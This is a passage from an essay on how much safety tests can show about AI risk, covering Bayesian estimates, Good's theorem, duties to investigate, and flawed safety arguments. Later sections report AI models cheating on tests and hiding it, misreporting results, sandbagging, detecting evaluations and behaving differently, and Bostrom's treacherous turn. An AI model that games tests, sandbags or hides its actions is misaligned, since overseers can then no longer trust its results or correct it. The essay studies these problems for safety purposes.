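Ruth begins with no opinion about the failure rate, so she treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. She then watches 998 independent trials without a failure. The standard formula for this case divides the number of failures plus one by the number of trials plus two, so she estimates the failure rate at 1/1,000, or 0.1 per cent.

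Omar has run no trials. He feels almost sure that the model is harmless, but admits he could be badly wrong. Statisticians might model his hunch as a Beta(0.01, 9.99) distribution, which has the same effect as having already seen a hundredth of a failure in ten trials. His estimate is therefore 0.01/10, which is also 0.1 per cent.

| | Ruth (998 clean trials) | Omar (a hunch) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.1% | 0.1% |
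| After one failure in the next trial | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| After 100 more clean trials instead | 0.09% | 0.009% |

One failure doubles Ruth's estimate, to 2/1,001, and multiplies Omar's by about 92, to 1.01/11. Omar's hunch amounts to a 98 per cent chance that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, usually far below, and a 2 per cent chance that it is higher, averaging about 5 per cent. A failure would be very unlikely if the rate were tiny, so when he sees one he concludes that the rate is not tiny.

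Omar is also reassured sooner. After 100 clean trials, his estimate is a tenth of Ruth's, though she has seen eleven times as many trials. His estimate is low mostly because he was nearly convinced at the start, and someone who didn't share his hunch would have no reason to accept the estimate.

If Ruth and Omar had to decide now, with no chance to learn more, the same choice would maximize expected value for both. Some people would still want Omar to be more cautious, because they think nobody should stake other people's lives on a hunch. But even someone who cares only about expected value should treat the two differently if there is time for more trials, because ten more could completely change Omar's mind but would barely affect Ruth's.

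Keynes assumed that relevant evidence always adds weight. According to *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments*, Jochen Runde has argued that new evidence can instead reveal that we know less than we thought. Suppose Ruth discovers that a software fault made her 998 trials repeat the same ten scenarios about a hundred times each, with identical results. This discovery is relevant, but it shows that she had only about ten trials' worth of evidence, so her estimate should rise to about 1/12, or 8 per cent.

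### How many clean trials it takes

Ruth can also work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p) to the power of n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So after n independent trials with no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For Ruth's 998 trials the limit is about 0.3 per cent, three times her estimate. A single failure would have raised the limit to about 4.7/n.

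Testers need about three million trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million. The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of a 3,000-person drug trial.

AI is easier to test than drugs in this respect, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. If each trial took an hour, one copy would need 342 years to complete three million, but 3,000 copies would need only about six weeks. But the trials must be independent and resemble real use. Testers who write variations on a few scenarios repeat Ruth's mistake on a larger scale, and the limit doesn't apply to criminals who would use the model in ways the testers don't try.

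Testing alone can't establish failure rates as low as those in aviation. To show that a fault occurs less than once in a billion flight-hours, engineers would need three billion hours without one, or about 342,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the one-in-a-billion rate is a target that engineers argue their design meets, not a rate they have measured. They can make that argument because they understand how the parts of an aircraft fail. Navaie thinks AI researchers can't yet calculate anything comparable because they lack a record of accidents like aviation's, can't list the ways a model might fail, and study systems that keep changing.

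### Good's theorem

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. According to Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, the American statistician L. J. Savage had shown this in 1954.

Suppose a developer can decide now whether to release a model, or look at a free test result first. Whatever she would do now, she could still do after seeing the result. So for each possible result, the best choice given that result is at least as good as the choice she would have made without it. She can average over the results, weighting each by how probable she thinks it is. If she planned to ignore the test, this average would equal the expected value of deciding now. If she plans to choose in the light of the test, it can't be lower. In symbols, where a stands for an action, e for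 a test result and EU for expected value,

Σ P(e) × max EU(a given e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a given e)

On the left side she chooses the best action for each result, and on the right side she chooses one action for all of them. The left side is larger if there is any chance of a result that would change her choice.

Good's theorem is about what the developer should expect before she runs a test, using her own probabilities. The test might still clear a dangerous model that she would otherwise have held back, in which case she would have done better not to run it. If her probabilities are badly wrong, testing could make things worse on average without her being able to tell.

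Good's proof also depends on several assumptions, and Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its general conclusion "clearly false". The evidence must be free in every way the person cares about, not just in money. A company that records an alarming result may have to produce it in court, so it may prefer to avoid even a test that costs almost nothing to run. Gathering the evidence also must not change the facts on which the decision depends. To find out whether a model could attack a power grid, testers may have to train it to do so, and thieves could then steal the trained copy. Finally, the person must be willing and able to act on what she learns. If a chief executive has promised investors a launch date and will keep to it whatever happens, the test can't improve his decision.

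Evidence doesn't have to be clear-cut to be useful. Graves extended the result to evidence that leaves people uncertain, using Richard Jeffrey's rule for revising beliefs. For example, a garbled log might only let a tester conclude that the model probably broke into the simulated network. She should still read it if doing so takes no time or money, and then be only as confident of the break-in as the log supports.

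### Testing a system that already looks safe enough

Suppose a system has a 0.05 per cent chance of being dangerous, releasing a safe system is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. The maximum acceptable risk is then about 0.1 per cent, twice the system's risk. Releasing the system without further testing has an expected value of 0.9995 − 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.4995. Holding it back is worth 0, so the developer should release it if those are the only options.

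Now suppose she can first run a free test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. The effect of the test is easiest to see with a million such systems.

| | Test flags | Test clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Safe | 49,975 | 949,525 | 999,500 |

Only 400 of the 50,375 systems that the test flags are dangerous, or about 0.8 per cent. Although more than 99 per cent of the flags are false alarms, a developer should hold back every flagged system, because 0.8 per cent is eight times the threshold. If she releases only the systems that the test clears, the expected value is 0.9495 − 0.0001 × 1,000, or about 0.8495.

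The test adds 0.35 per system, more than a third of the value of a successful release. For every million systems, it prevents 400 catastrophes, which adds 0.4 per system, but wrongly stops 49,975 safe systems, which loses about 0.05 per system. If the test took four months, and each year's delay lost a twentieth of the gain from release, the test's benefit would still be about 21 times the loss from delay.

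The test is worth so much only because a catastrophe would be so bad. If a catastrophe were 10 times as bad as success is good, the threshold would be about 9 per cent, as it was for Jeffrey's skater. A flag would raise the risk to only 0.8 per cent, so the developer should release the system whatever the test showed. The test would then be worth nothing, and obeying it would leave her worse off, because she would hold back safe systems for little benefit. A flag from this test should change her decision only if a catastrophe is at least about 125 times as bad as success is good.

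A developer shouldn't stop testing just because the estimated risk is below the threshold. She has to ask whether any result she might get would raise the estimate above it, and how much loss she would avoid by finding out. The higher the stakes, the more often even an unreliable test is worth running.

### The duty to find out

Good's theorem shows that someone who wants the best outcome should look at free evidence. It doesn't establish whether she wrongs other people by not looking. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, argues that people have a moral duty to investigate, which grows with the moral importance of what they are about to do. Suppose Jack and Jill each want to know whether anyone is inside an abandoned house. Jack is counting the town's residents, so he only needs to knock, look in and shout a few times. Jill is about to demolish the house, so she may have to check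 every room, perhaps twice.

If Jill only shouts through the door, Guerrero thinks we could describe her mistake in two ways. Either she is justified in believing the house is empty but may not act on that belief, or her plans mean she isn't justified in believing it. Only the second description makes justification depend on the stakes, as pragmatic encroachment does. Guerrero doesn't choose between the two, because Jill has to go back and look either way. A purist can therefore agree that Jill has a greater duty to investigate than Jack.

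People often can't excuse themselves by saying that a question never occurred to them. Brandon, who is inviting his neighbours to a street party, needn't have wondered whether anyone lives in the abandoned house, but it would be outrageous for Jill not to have wondered. Guerrero thinks people should generally check for the obvious facts that would make their action wrong, but only those they could reasonably be expected to discover. In another of his examples, Clint turns on his kitchen light with one of two switches, and in some wholly obscure way this gives two people in New York heart attacks. Clint isn't to blame. Neither is a president who consulted a wide range of experts, thought hard, and signed a law that did more harm than good. Unlike Clint, the designers of a powerful AI model know that it might be dangerous and can name some of the ways.

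Someone can investigate properly and still not know the answer. Guerrero discusses the case of Douglas, who has tried hard to work out whether killing a pig for dinner would be wrong and remains unsure. Douglas has plenty of other good food, but kills the pig because he likes the taste. Guerrero thinks Douglas is to blame for killing it, though not for his ignorance. Guerrero defends a principle he calls Don't Know, Don't Kill, under which you are to blame for killing a living thing if you know that you don't know whether it has significant moral status, unless you believe that something of substantial moral importance compels you to kill it.

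The principle is about which living things matter morally, and Guerrero applies it to eating animals and to some unusual cases of abortion. It would need changes before it could apply to an AI system that might cause a catastrophe. Read strictly, it might also blame a woman for using paper without a good reason, even if she is 95 per cent sure that trees have no moral status. Guerrero considers applying it only to people who are less than, say, 80 per cent sure. That might be reasonable for trees, but a developer who was 99 per cent sure that its model was safe would then be free to release it, even if a mistake could kill millions. The confidence required of developers would therefore have to depend on the size of the possible harm, as it does in the threshold formula.

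Guerrero also discusses a similar principle about driving. It seems absurd that people should give up their cars because they can't be certain of not hurting anyone, and he thinks the answer is again that most drivers are fairly sure they won't. But he imagines a driver who was really unsure whether her journeys would do catastrophic harm, and who had to explain herself to one of the victims. She could say only that she knew it might happen, but "I really hate the bus."

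Sometimes people have to investigate long before they make a decision. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) describes a lifeguard who leaves her training for ten minutes to smoke, knowing that she might miss something important. She misses the procedure for resuscitating infants. Later she pulls a drowning infant out of a pool and performs standard resuscitation, and the infant dies, although the correct procedure would have saved it. She did what she knew how to do, so if she is to blame, it is for leaving the training. Similarly, a company could test a finished model as thoroughly as its tools allowed but still be at fault for not having developed better tools over the previous three years.

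### What inquirers owe to their own questions

Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, is more concerned with what people should do once they have begun an inquiry. "Zetetic" means related to inquiry and comes from a Greek verb for seeking. Her central principle is that if you want to find out the answer to a question, you ought to do what is necessary to find it out. She thinks this conflicts with ordinary ideas about belief. Suppose you have to count the windows of the Chrysler Building in New York, so you stand outside Grand Central Station for an hour and concentrate. Philosophers usually assume that you are always permitted to learn what your evidence shows. But if you learned all the other facts available to you, about the crowd, the traffic and everything you already know, you would lose count.

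Friedman's principle applies only to people who want an answer. A company that would rather not know whether its model could help someone make a weapon can skip testing without breaking her principle, but it would break Guerrero's. Friedman's example also suggests that concentrating on one question can be a weakness in safety work. Testers who are counting successful break-ins may not notice that the model has been deleting its own logs.

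Other philosophers doubt there is a conflict. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, argues that the norms of inquiry are practical rather than distinctively about knowledge or justified belief. *Inquiry and the epistemic* holds that norms of belief and norms of inquiry answer different kinds of question. If they are right, Omar could reasonably think, on the little evidence he has, that the risk is 0.1 per cent, and still be wrong to have stopped investigating.

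### When to stop

An obvious rule is to investigate until more evidence would cost more than it is worth. Suppose the system passes the developer's test, which lowers the risk from 0.05 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, and she can run another test of the same quality whose mistakes are independent of the first test's. If the second test flagged the system, the risk would rise to about 0.17 per cent, which is over the threshold, so the test is still worth about 0.034. If the system passes again, the risk falls to about 0.002 per cent. A flag from a third test would then raise it only to about 0.035 per cent, and the developer would still release the system, so the third test is worth nothing.

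But she shouldn't necessarily stop there. If she ran two more tests and both flagged the system, the risk would be about 0.56 per cent and she should hold it back. The two tests together are worth about 0.012, although the third test alone is worth nothing. A developer who asks only whether the next test is worth running by itself may therefore stop too soon. She has to consider whole programmes of testing, which is much harder because she must guess what she might learn later and what she would then do.

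The rule also handles delay badly when the stakes are extreme. If a catastrophe would be a billion times as bad as success is good, lowering the risk by one in a hundred million is worth ten times the entire gain from releasing the system. Delay can lose at most that gain, so under the rule the developer should keep testing forever, or at least until nobody could lower the risk any further. Some people would welcome this conclusion, but testing forever amounts to a decision not to release, and they should defend it as one. Evidence also goes out of date. The developer may alter the model several times during six weeks of trials, so the results may no longer describe the current version.

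Sometimes the only way to get the evidence is to build the system, and Bostrom may well be right that researchers would learn fastest that way. But building it could itself cause a disaster, through theft of the weights or damage during training. Suppose this adds a separate 0.01 per cent risk of catastrophe. With the same stakes as before, the expected loss is 0.1, and since building, testing and then perhaps releasing the system is otherwise worth about 0.85, the developer should go ahead. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is 1, and she should not build the system even to find out whether it is safe. She has to judge which figure is closer before she can test the system, using only indirect evidence such as the behaviour of smaller models and the record of her own security team. She could also build the system in steps and study it after each one, but a series of small increases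 in ability might still end in a sudden change that the earlier steps gave no reason to expect.

The most awkward difficulty is accounting for dangers that nobody has thought of. To work out what a test is worth, the developer has to list what might be true and what the test might show, and she can't include a danger nobody has imagined. Ruth's trials have the same limitation, since they cover only attempts to get round the restrictions, so she learns nothing from them about what else the model might do. Navaie writes that no finite set of tests can completely establish the safety of a capable AI system, because its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited.

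Testers can at least estimate the chance that the next fault they find will be of a new kind. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If testers have recorded 200 faults, and 12 of them are of kinds seen only once, the chance is about 6 per cent. Testers would be unwise to stop while that figure was high. A low figure is less informative, because it applies only if they keep searching in the same way, and a different team might immediately find something new. One remedy is to give some testers no assigned question. Another is to let a few supervised users try the system first, while the company can still withdraw it, but that doesn't help with a danger that would be irreversible the first time it appeared.

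### Duties for safety researchers

Navaie's July 2026 paper proposes rules for the research behind AI safety claims. Its guiding idea is that the more severe and irreversible the harm would be if a claim were wrong, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Navaie describes eight duties. Researchers should register their hypotheses in advance and release their code, data and models, except where release would be dangerous. They should report all their results, including failures, and disclose who funded them. They should claim no more than their evidence supports, and get at least one independent team to try to break any major safety claim. They should keep their datasets and models available in clearly labelled versions, and publish hostile reviews alongside their work. They should maintain a list of what they don't know, with numbers where possible, and keep speculation separate from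 fact. The paper's scoring guide broadens the last duty to saying which decisions a claim can support and what would make it out of date.

Not all research has to meet every duty. Navaie sets minimum requirements according to what people will use the claim for.

| Kind of claim | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|
| Early ideas | Label conjectures, list the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest |
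| Findings that guide further research | Plan the analysis in advance, report null results and publish what others need to repeat the work |
| Claims that a method makes catastrophic or deceptive failures less likely | Get an independent replication or hostile test, publish a report of attempts to break the method and audit the uncertainties |
| Claims that people use to justify deployment or government decisions | Fulfil all eight duties, apart from documented exceptions for dangerous information |

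This is much like Guerrero's distinction between Jack and Jill. Suppose researchers find that a training method makes models more honest. A careful analysis might be enough if other researchers are only using the finding to decide what to study next. If a company cites the same finding as a reason to release a model, someone should first have tried hard to prove it wrong.

Navaie intends these duties to produce a record that outsiders can check and challenge, and doesn't claim that they would show any system to be safe. The paper compares this with clinical trials, which can't cover every kind of patient but still make claims about drugs more reliable. This seems a sensible response to dangers that nobody has thought of, since an outsider with the full record might think of one. But it doesn't settle when the record is good enough for a developer to act on.

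Present practice seems to fall far short of these standards. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations but none of the ten cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attempt to break its main claim. One person scored the papers, and the study calculates that, with so small a sample, up to about 28 per cent of such papers might have some independent check. A separate audit of eight influential papers gave all eight zero for keeping a structured account of their uncertainties. Navaie chose these papers as illustrations, and a second person scored only three of them. The paper reports that independent checking also scored near zero throughout, but its own table shows average marks of between 0.75 and 1 out of 2 in three of the four research areas.

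Hostile replication takes time and money, and a company that pays for it alone may fall behind its competitors. Navaie therefore suggests that funders set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety-research budgets for teams with credible plans to refute prominent claims. Navaie also suggests using a lottery to decide which of the most consequential claims outsiders check, so that companies can't steer the checkers away from their weakest results.

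## Why tests and arguments support only limited confidence

However many trials a developer runs, its estimate of the risk depends on an argument that may contain a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that when an expert reports a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, that figure assumes the expert's reasoning is sound. The chance that the reasoning is unsound is usually far greater than one in a billion.

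Let X stand for the disaster and A for the claim that the argument is sound. The rules of probability give

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the expert's argument gives a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1 per cent if it is. The total risk is then about 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the expert's figure. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would barely change this total, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would roughly halve it. Even a proof that the disaster is impossible leaves some risk, because the proof might be wrong.

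Doubts about the argument behind a tiny risk estimate, such as one in a billion, push the estimate up, because almost any other figure is higher. Uncertainty can also lower an estimate that starts high, so a person who argues that AI is 99 per cent certain to kill everyone should reduce that figure to allow for mistakes.

Ord and colleagues admit that their own paper might be wrong. Someone who thought there was a 90 per cent chance that it is wrong and that reports should be taken at face value would still have to give the corrected figure a weight of 10 per cent. In the example above, that makes the risk about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the expert's estimate.

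### How often arguments go wrong

Nobody knows how often safety arguments are flawed, but Ord and colleagues collected related evidence from medical research and hospitals. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about six papers per 100,000. Researchers estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time, even though they know a patient's life may depend on the calculation.

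An argument can fail in its theory, in its model of the particular case, or in its calculations. Lord Kelvin greatly underestimated the Earth's age, at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from inside. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out how one form of lithium would react. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

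### The collider reviews

Ord and colleagues use particle colliders as a real case. These machines smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, and some people feared that a collision might create a black hole or a clump of "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. Physicists responded with evidence from cosmic rays, particles from space that have been striking the Moon, the stars and the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce. The Moon has survived these collisions, so they are presumably harmless.

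The safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, relied on a study that used this kind of evidence to put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion for each year of running. The study's argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the study's upper limit on the risk.

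In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if collisions often destroyed planets, any observers would be on a planet that had survived, so they would see the same long record of survival. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with estimates of when planets formed. If such disasters were common, most observers should be on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. After this correction, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

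The reviewers of the Large Hadron Collider were better protected against mistakes because they gave three arguments about black holes and needed the later ones only if the earlier ones failed. First, several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would vanish almost at once. Second, a black hole that didn't vanish would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, with no ill effect so far. Third, if black holes were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than it will otherwise last, or cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

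Ord and colleagues praised this work but did not think it was enough. They considered a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, at a time when 6.5 billion people were alive. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent to meet that limit. They thought a claim that the chance was this low needed a substantial argument. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists behind the black-hole review spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Any believable chance of a mistake is far larger than that, so such a small number adds no assurance.

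The 0.15 per cent is the weakest part of their case. Most mistakes in a paper about black holes would leave the Earth as safe as before, as did the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found. A physicist could reasonably put the figure well below 0.15 per cent, though that would be a judgment, and Ord and colleagues say that their own numbers are only illustrations. The collider has since run for years without harm, but nobody would have been left to record the other outcome, and a good result doesn't show that the decision to run it was right, just as a safe voyage would not have justified Clifford's shipowner.

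### Why AI has no cosmic rays

The collider's defenders could say that similar collisions had already happened many times in nature, at higher energies. There is no comparable natural evidence for a new AI system. Earlier models are the closest substitute, but they are usually less capable than the new one, so evidence from them is more like evidence from a weaker collider.

AI developers also lack the well-tested theory that the physicists had, and, as Navaie pointed out, they can't list the ways a model might fail. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers working on aircraft or railways expect the same input to produce the same output, whereas a model's behaviour can change sharply with its size, the wording of a request or further training. Evaluators often have no correct answers to compare the model's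 answers with, so they may conclude only that it is no worse than an existing system that nobody ever certified. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form.

All this makes it hard to defend a 0.1 per cent chance of a flaw in a safety argument for a powerful model. Suppose instead that an argument puts the risk at 0.01 per cent but has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 5 per cent if it is. The total risk is then about 0.51 per cent. If the threshold is 0.1 per cent, as in the earlier examples, the argument's estimate is a tenth of the threshold, but the total risk is about five times the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor would rightly say that the 10 and 5 per cent figures are guesses, but a developer that quotes 0.01 per cent as the whole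 risk is also guessing, by assuming that both can be ignored.

### Abilities that a test fails to show

A test can miss a dangerous ability because the testers don't try hard enough to draw it out, or because the model underperforms on the test, which O'Brien calls *sandbagging* in *Evaluation Awareness*. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warns in its 2026 Risk Report that a model might sandbag because someone told it to or by its own choice, for instance to make its release more likely.

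Cheating can make a score uninterpretable even if nothing is hidden on purpose. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit group that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the "50 per cent time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time that people, rather than the model, would need for tasks the model completes half the time, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Sol exploited faults in the test software, extracted answers it wasn't meant to see and tried to hide what it had done, and it cheated more often than any publicly available model METR had tested. The estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

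| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Counting cheating as failure may wrongly treat a model that took a shortcut as unable to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits a model with days of skilled work when it only found a bug. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the resulting interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. If a regulator wanted extra safeguards for any model that could do a 40-hour week's work, Sol would fall below the line under METR's usual rule and above it under the other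 two. More trials of the same kind would not settle which rule is right.

### Conditions that differ from the test

*A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes a test in which a model designs a company's security systems. The test is so realistic that the model treats it as real work. But the developer then uses the model in a different cybersecurity role, with different tools and colleagues, so a good test result may not carry over. Every test has this weakness to some degree, even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

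Watching the model in real use avoids some of the problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) says that the company monitors its own staff's use of new models, and it lists the limits of doing so. Its researchers' work isn't like everyone else's, its monitors may miss misbehaviour, and rare failures may take a long time to turn up. Safeguards that block a bad action also prevent the company from learning what the model would have done without them, and some failures are too harmful to wait for.

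### Tests that share one flaw

Ruth's 998 trials turned out to be ten scenarios repeated. Different methods of testing can also share a flaw. Suppose a company uses three kinds of test, each of which misses a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, only one dangerous model in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 5 per cent of dangerous models can tell when they are in any of these tests and behave well throughout, at least 5 per cent will get past, about 50 times as many. Adding more tests of the same sort would hardly help, because passing them all could never cut the risk much below a twentieth of its original level.

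Two testing methods can share a weakness even when they seem independent. Besides using fixed sets of test tasks, OpenAI replays real conversations, with names and other identifying details removed, and has a new model continue from the same point. These tasks come from real users, but when they involve tools, another AI model has to simulate the tools' replies. Inconsistencies in those replies can reveal that the setting is artificial. OpenAI acknowledges that both methods have this weakness.

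### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. In an early measurement, the MATS research programme and Apollo Research showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1, the best model scored 0.83, and 0.95 when the transcripts showed AI agents at work, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. The models also labelled too many transcripts as tests, so some of their apparent skill came from a bias toward that answer.

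Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In *WARP*, researchers tested whether web-browsing agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. When the researchers added a line saying that the task was an evaluation, the attacks succeeded less often, by 10.9 percentage points on one benchmark, while an unrelated line of the same length had no such effect. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which a model misbehaved covertly more often after researchers removed the parts of its reasoning that mentioned being tested. Both findings suggest that a good score can exaggerate how safe a model is. The problem isn't confined to American companies. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

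Models' tendency to behave differently when they detect a test may be growing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which two Anthropic models were given a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs, and in 53 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. With the same change, the rate for its successor, Fable 5.2, fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The experiment tried only one sentence in one artificial environment, but a developer who had assumed that the newer model would respond to such cues as little as the older one did would have been wrong.

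OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), however, found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied behaved worse in a safety test than in similar situations in real use, the opposite of what most people feared. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' success rates at respecting warnings were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in real use. Their written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs, depending on the model, and in 5 to 24 per cent of real cases.

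The models' guess about the purpose of the test mattered most. Runs in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. Runs in which it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because a model that takes a warning for a planted trick will ignore it. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was in a test, the results did not change significantly, but naming the right purpose raised the success rate a lot and naming the wrong one lowered it a lot.

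The study covered only six models and matched tests to real cases only roughly. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that today's models carefully behave better for testers. A test that makes a model look worse than it is will raise false alarms rather than miss dangers. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still rank them. But a ranking is not enough to decide whether a risk is below 0.1 per cent. OpenAI also says that its models get better at spotting artificial settings as they become more capable, and that evidence sufficient for one generation may not be sufficient for the next.

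These studies mostly detect awareness by reading what a model writes. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the openly available models it examined rarely mentioned being tested when a scenario tempted them to misbehave, and warns that a model might act on awareness it never expresses. Researchers can look for unexpressed awareness by measuring activity inside the model, but Anthropic admits that its measures of awareness are imperfect and that its models may recognise tests more often than its staff believe.

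### Danaher's objection

In *Superintelligence*, written before there was much evidence of this kind, Bostrom gave a reason to distrust good test results. An AI system with aims hostile to ours might work out that humans were testing it, behave well until they could no longer stop it, and then turn on them. He called this the *treacherous turn*. Such a system might also fail some tests on purpose to hide how capable it was.

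Danaher, a legal scholar, compares this with an argument about God in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). Atheists often say that a good God would not let a deer burn to death in a forest fire if nobody could benefit. Sceptical theists reply that humans understand too little to tell whether the suffering serves some greater good. In his view, Bostrom and the sceptical theists both defend a momentous belief by denying that people can infer how things are from how they seem, and both do so by contrasting our limited minds with a far superior one.

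Some theists argue that suffering may always serve a purpose beyond our understanding. Critics reply that a theist who believes this would have no idea whether to free a bleeding child found tied to a tree in the woods. Danaher thinks Bostrom's argument that an AI could hide its intelligence raises a narrower problem, which affects only our dealings with AI. If a system can hide its intelligence, a dangerous one may already exist. Danaher's examples from 2015 were Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM program that played on a television quiz show. He also compares Bostrom's position with David Hume's argument that past sunrises can't show that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume may have been right, but people sensibly go to bed without worrying about it.

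Danaher then draws two opposite conclusions and doesn't choose between them. One is that the treacherous turn commits people to absurd beliefs, so they should drop or revise the idea and keep trusting careful tests. The other is that if Bostrom is right to take such possibilities seriously, he is not worried enough. In that case, everyone should stop AI research now and hope that no existing system has already turned against us. Even AI's benefits would be no reassurance, because a hostile system might provide them for a while as part of its plan.

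Danaher's objection is strong against anyone who holds that good behaviour can never be evidence of safety, though he allows that Bostrom may not hold this. Someone who would not change their mind whatever a test showed can't claim to have learned from a bad result, at least if they expected it.

### How much good behaviour is worth

Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety in systems that are more capable of strategy. A spelling checker behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, but a system that can recognise a test and see what it would gain by passing might behave differently when it is being tested.

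Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, and safe models always pass a certain test. How much a pass should lower that 1 per cent depends on how often dangerous models also pass.

| Chance that a dangerous model passes | Risk after the model passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% |

Danaher attacks only the position in the bottom row. A model too weak to deceive anyone, such as Watson, belongs near the top, so we can trust tests of it. Where a new model belongs is partly a factual question. Redwood Research suggests that developers could in theory answer it by measuring abilities such as noticing a test, or planning to fake good behaviour without alerting the systems that monitor the model's reasoning. If a model is poor at these, its good behaviour is some evidence that it is safe.

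A model that is good at hiding things might also hide that ability. Developers can partly get round this by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors, who don't know what it is, to find it. Redwood Research mentions that auditors recently failed such an exercise. A failure like that is bad news, but it usefully gives the developer a reason to move down the table.

The difficulty would be worst if a model could go from no skill at deception to perfect skill without anyone seeing a stage in between. So far, people have seen many such stages. Sol tried to cover its tracks, and METR noticed. Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers in its own solutions, and peralice at first blamed the automatic graders' complaints on bugs in the graders, then checked and found that the complaints were right. These examples make Bostrom's worry much less outlandish than it looked in 2015. They also count against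 Danaher's more drastic conclusion, because tests can find clumsy deception, but they don't show that the next model will be as clumsy.

### A standard that nobody can meet

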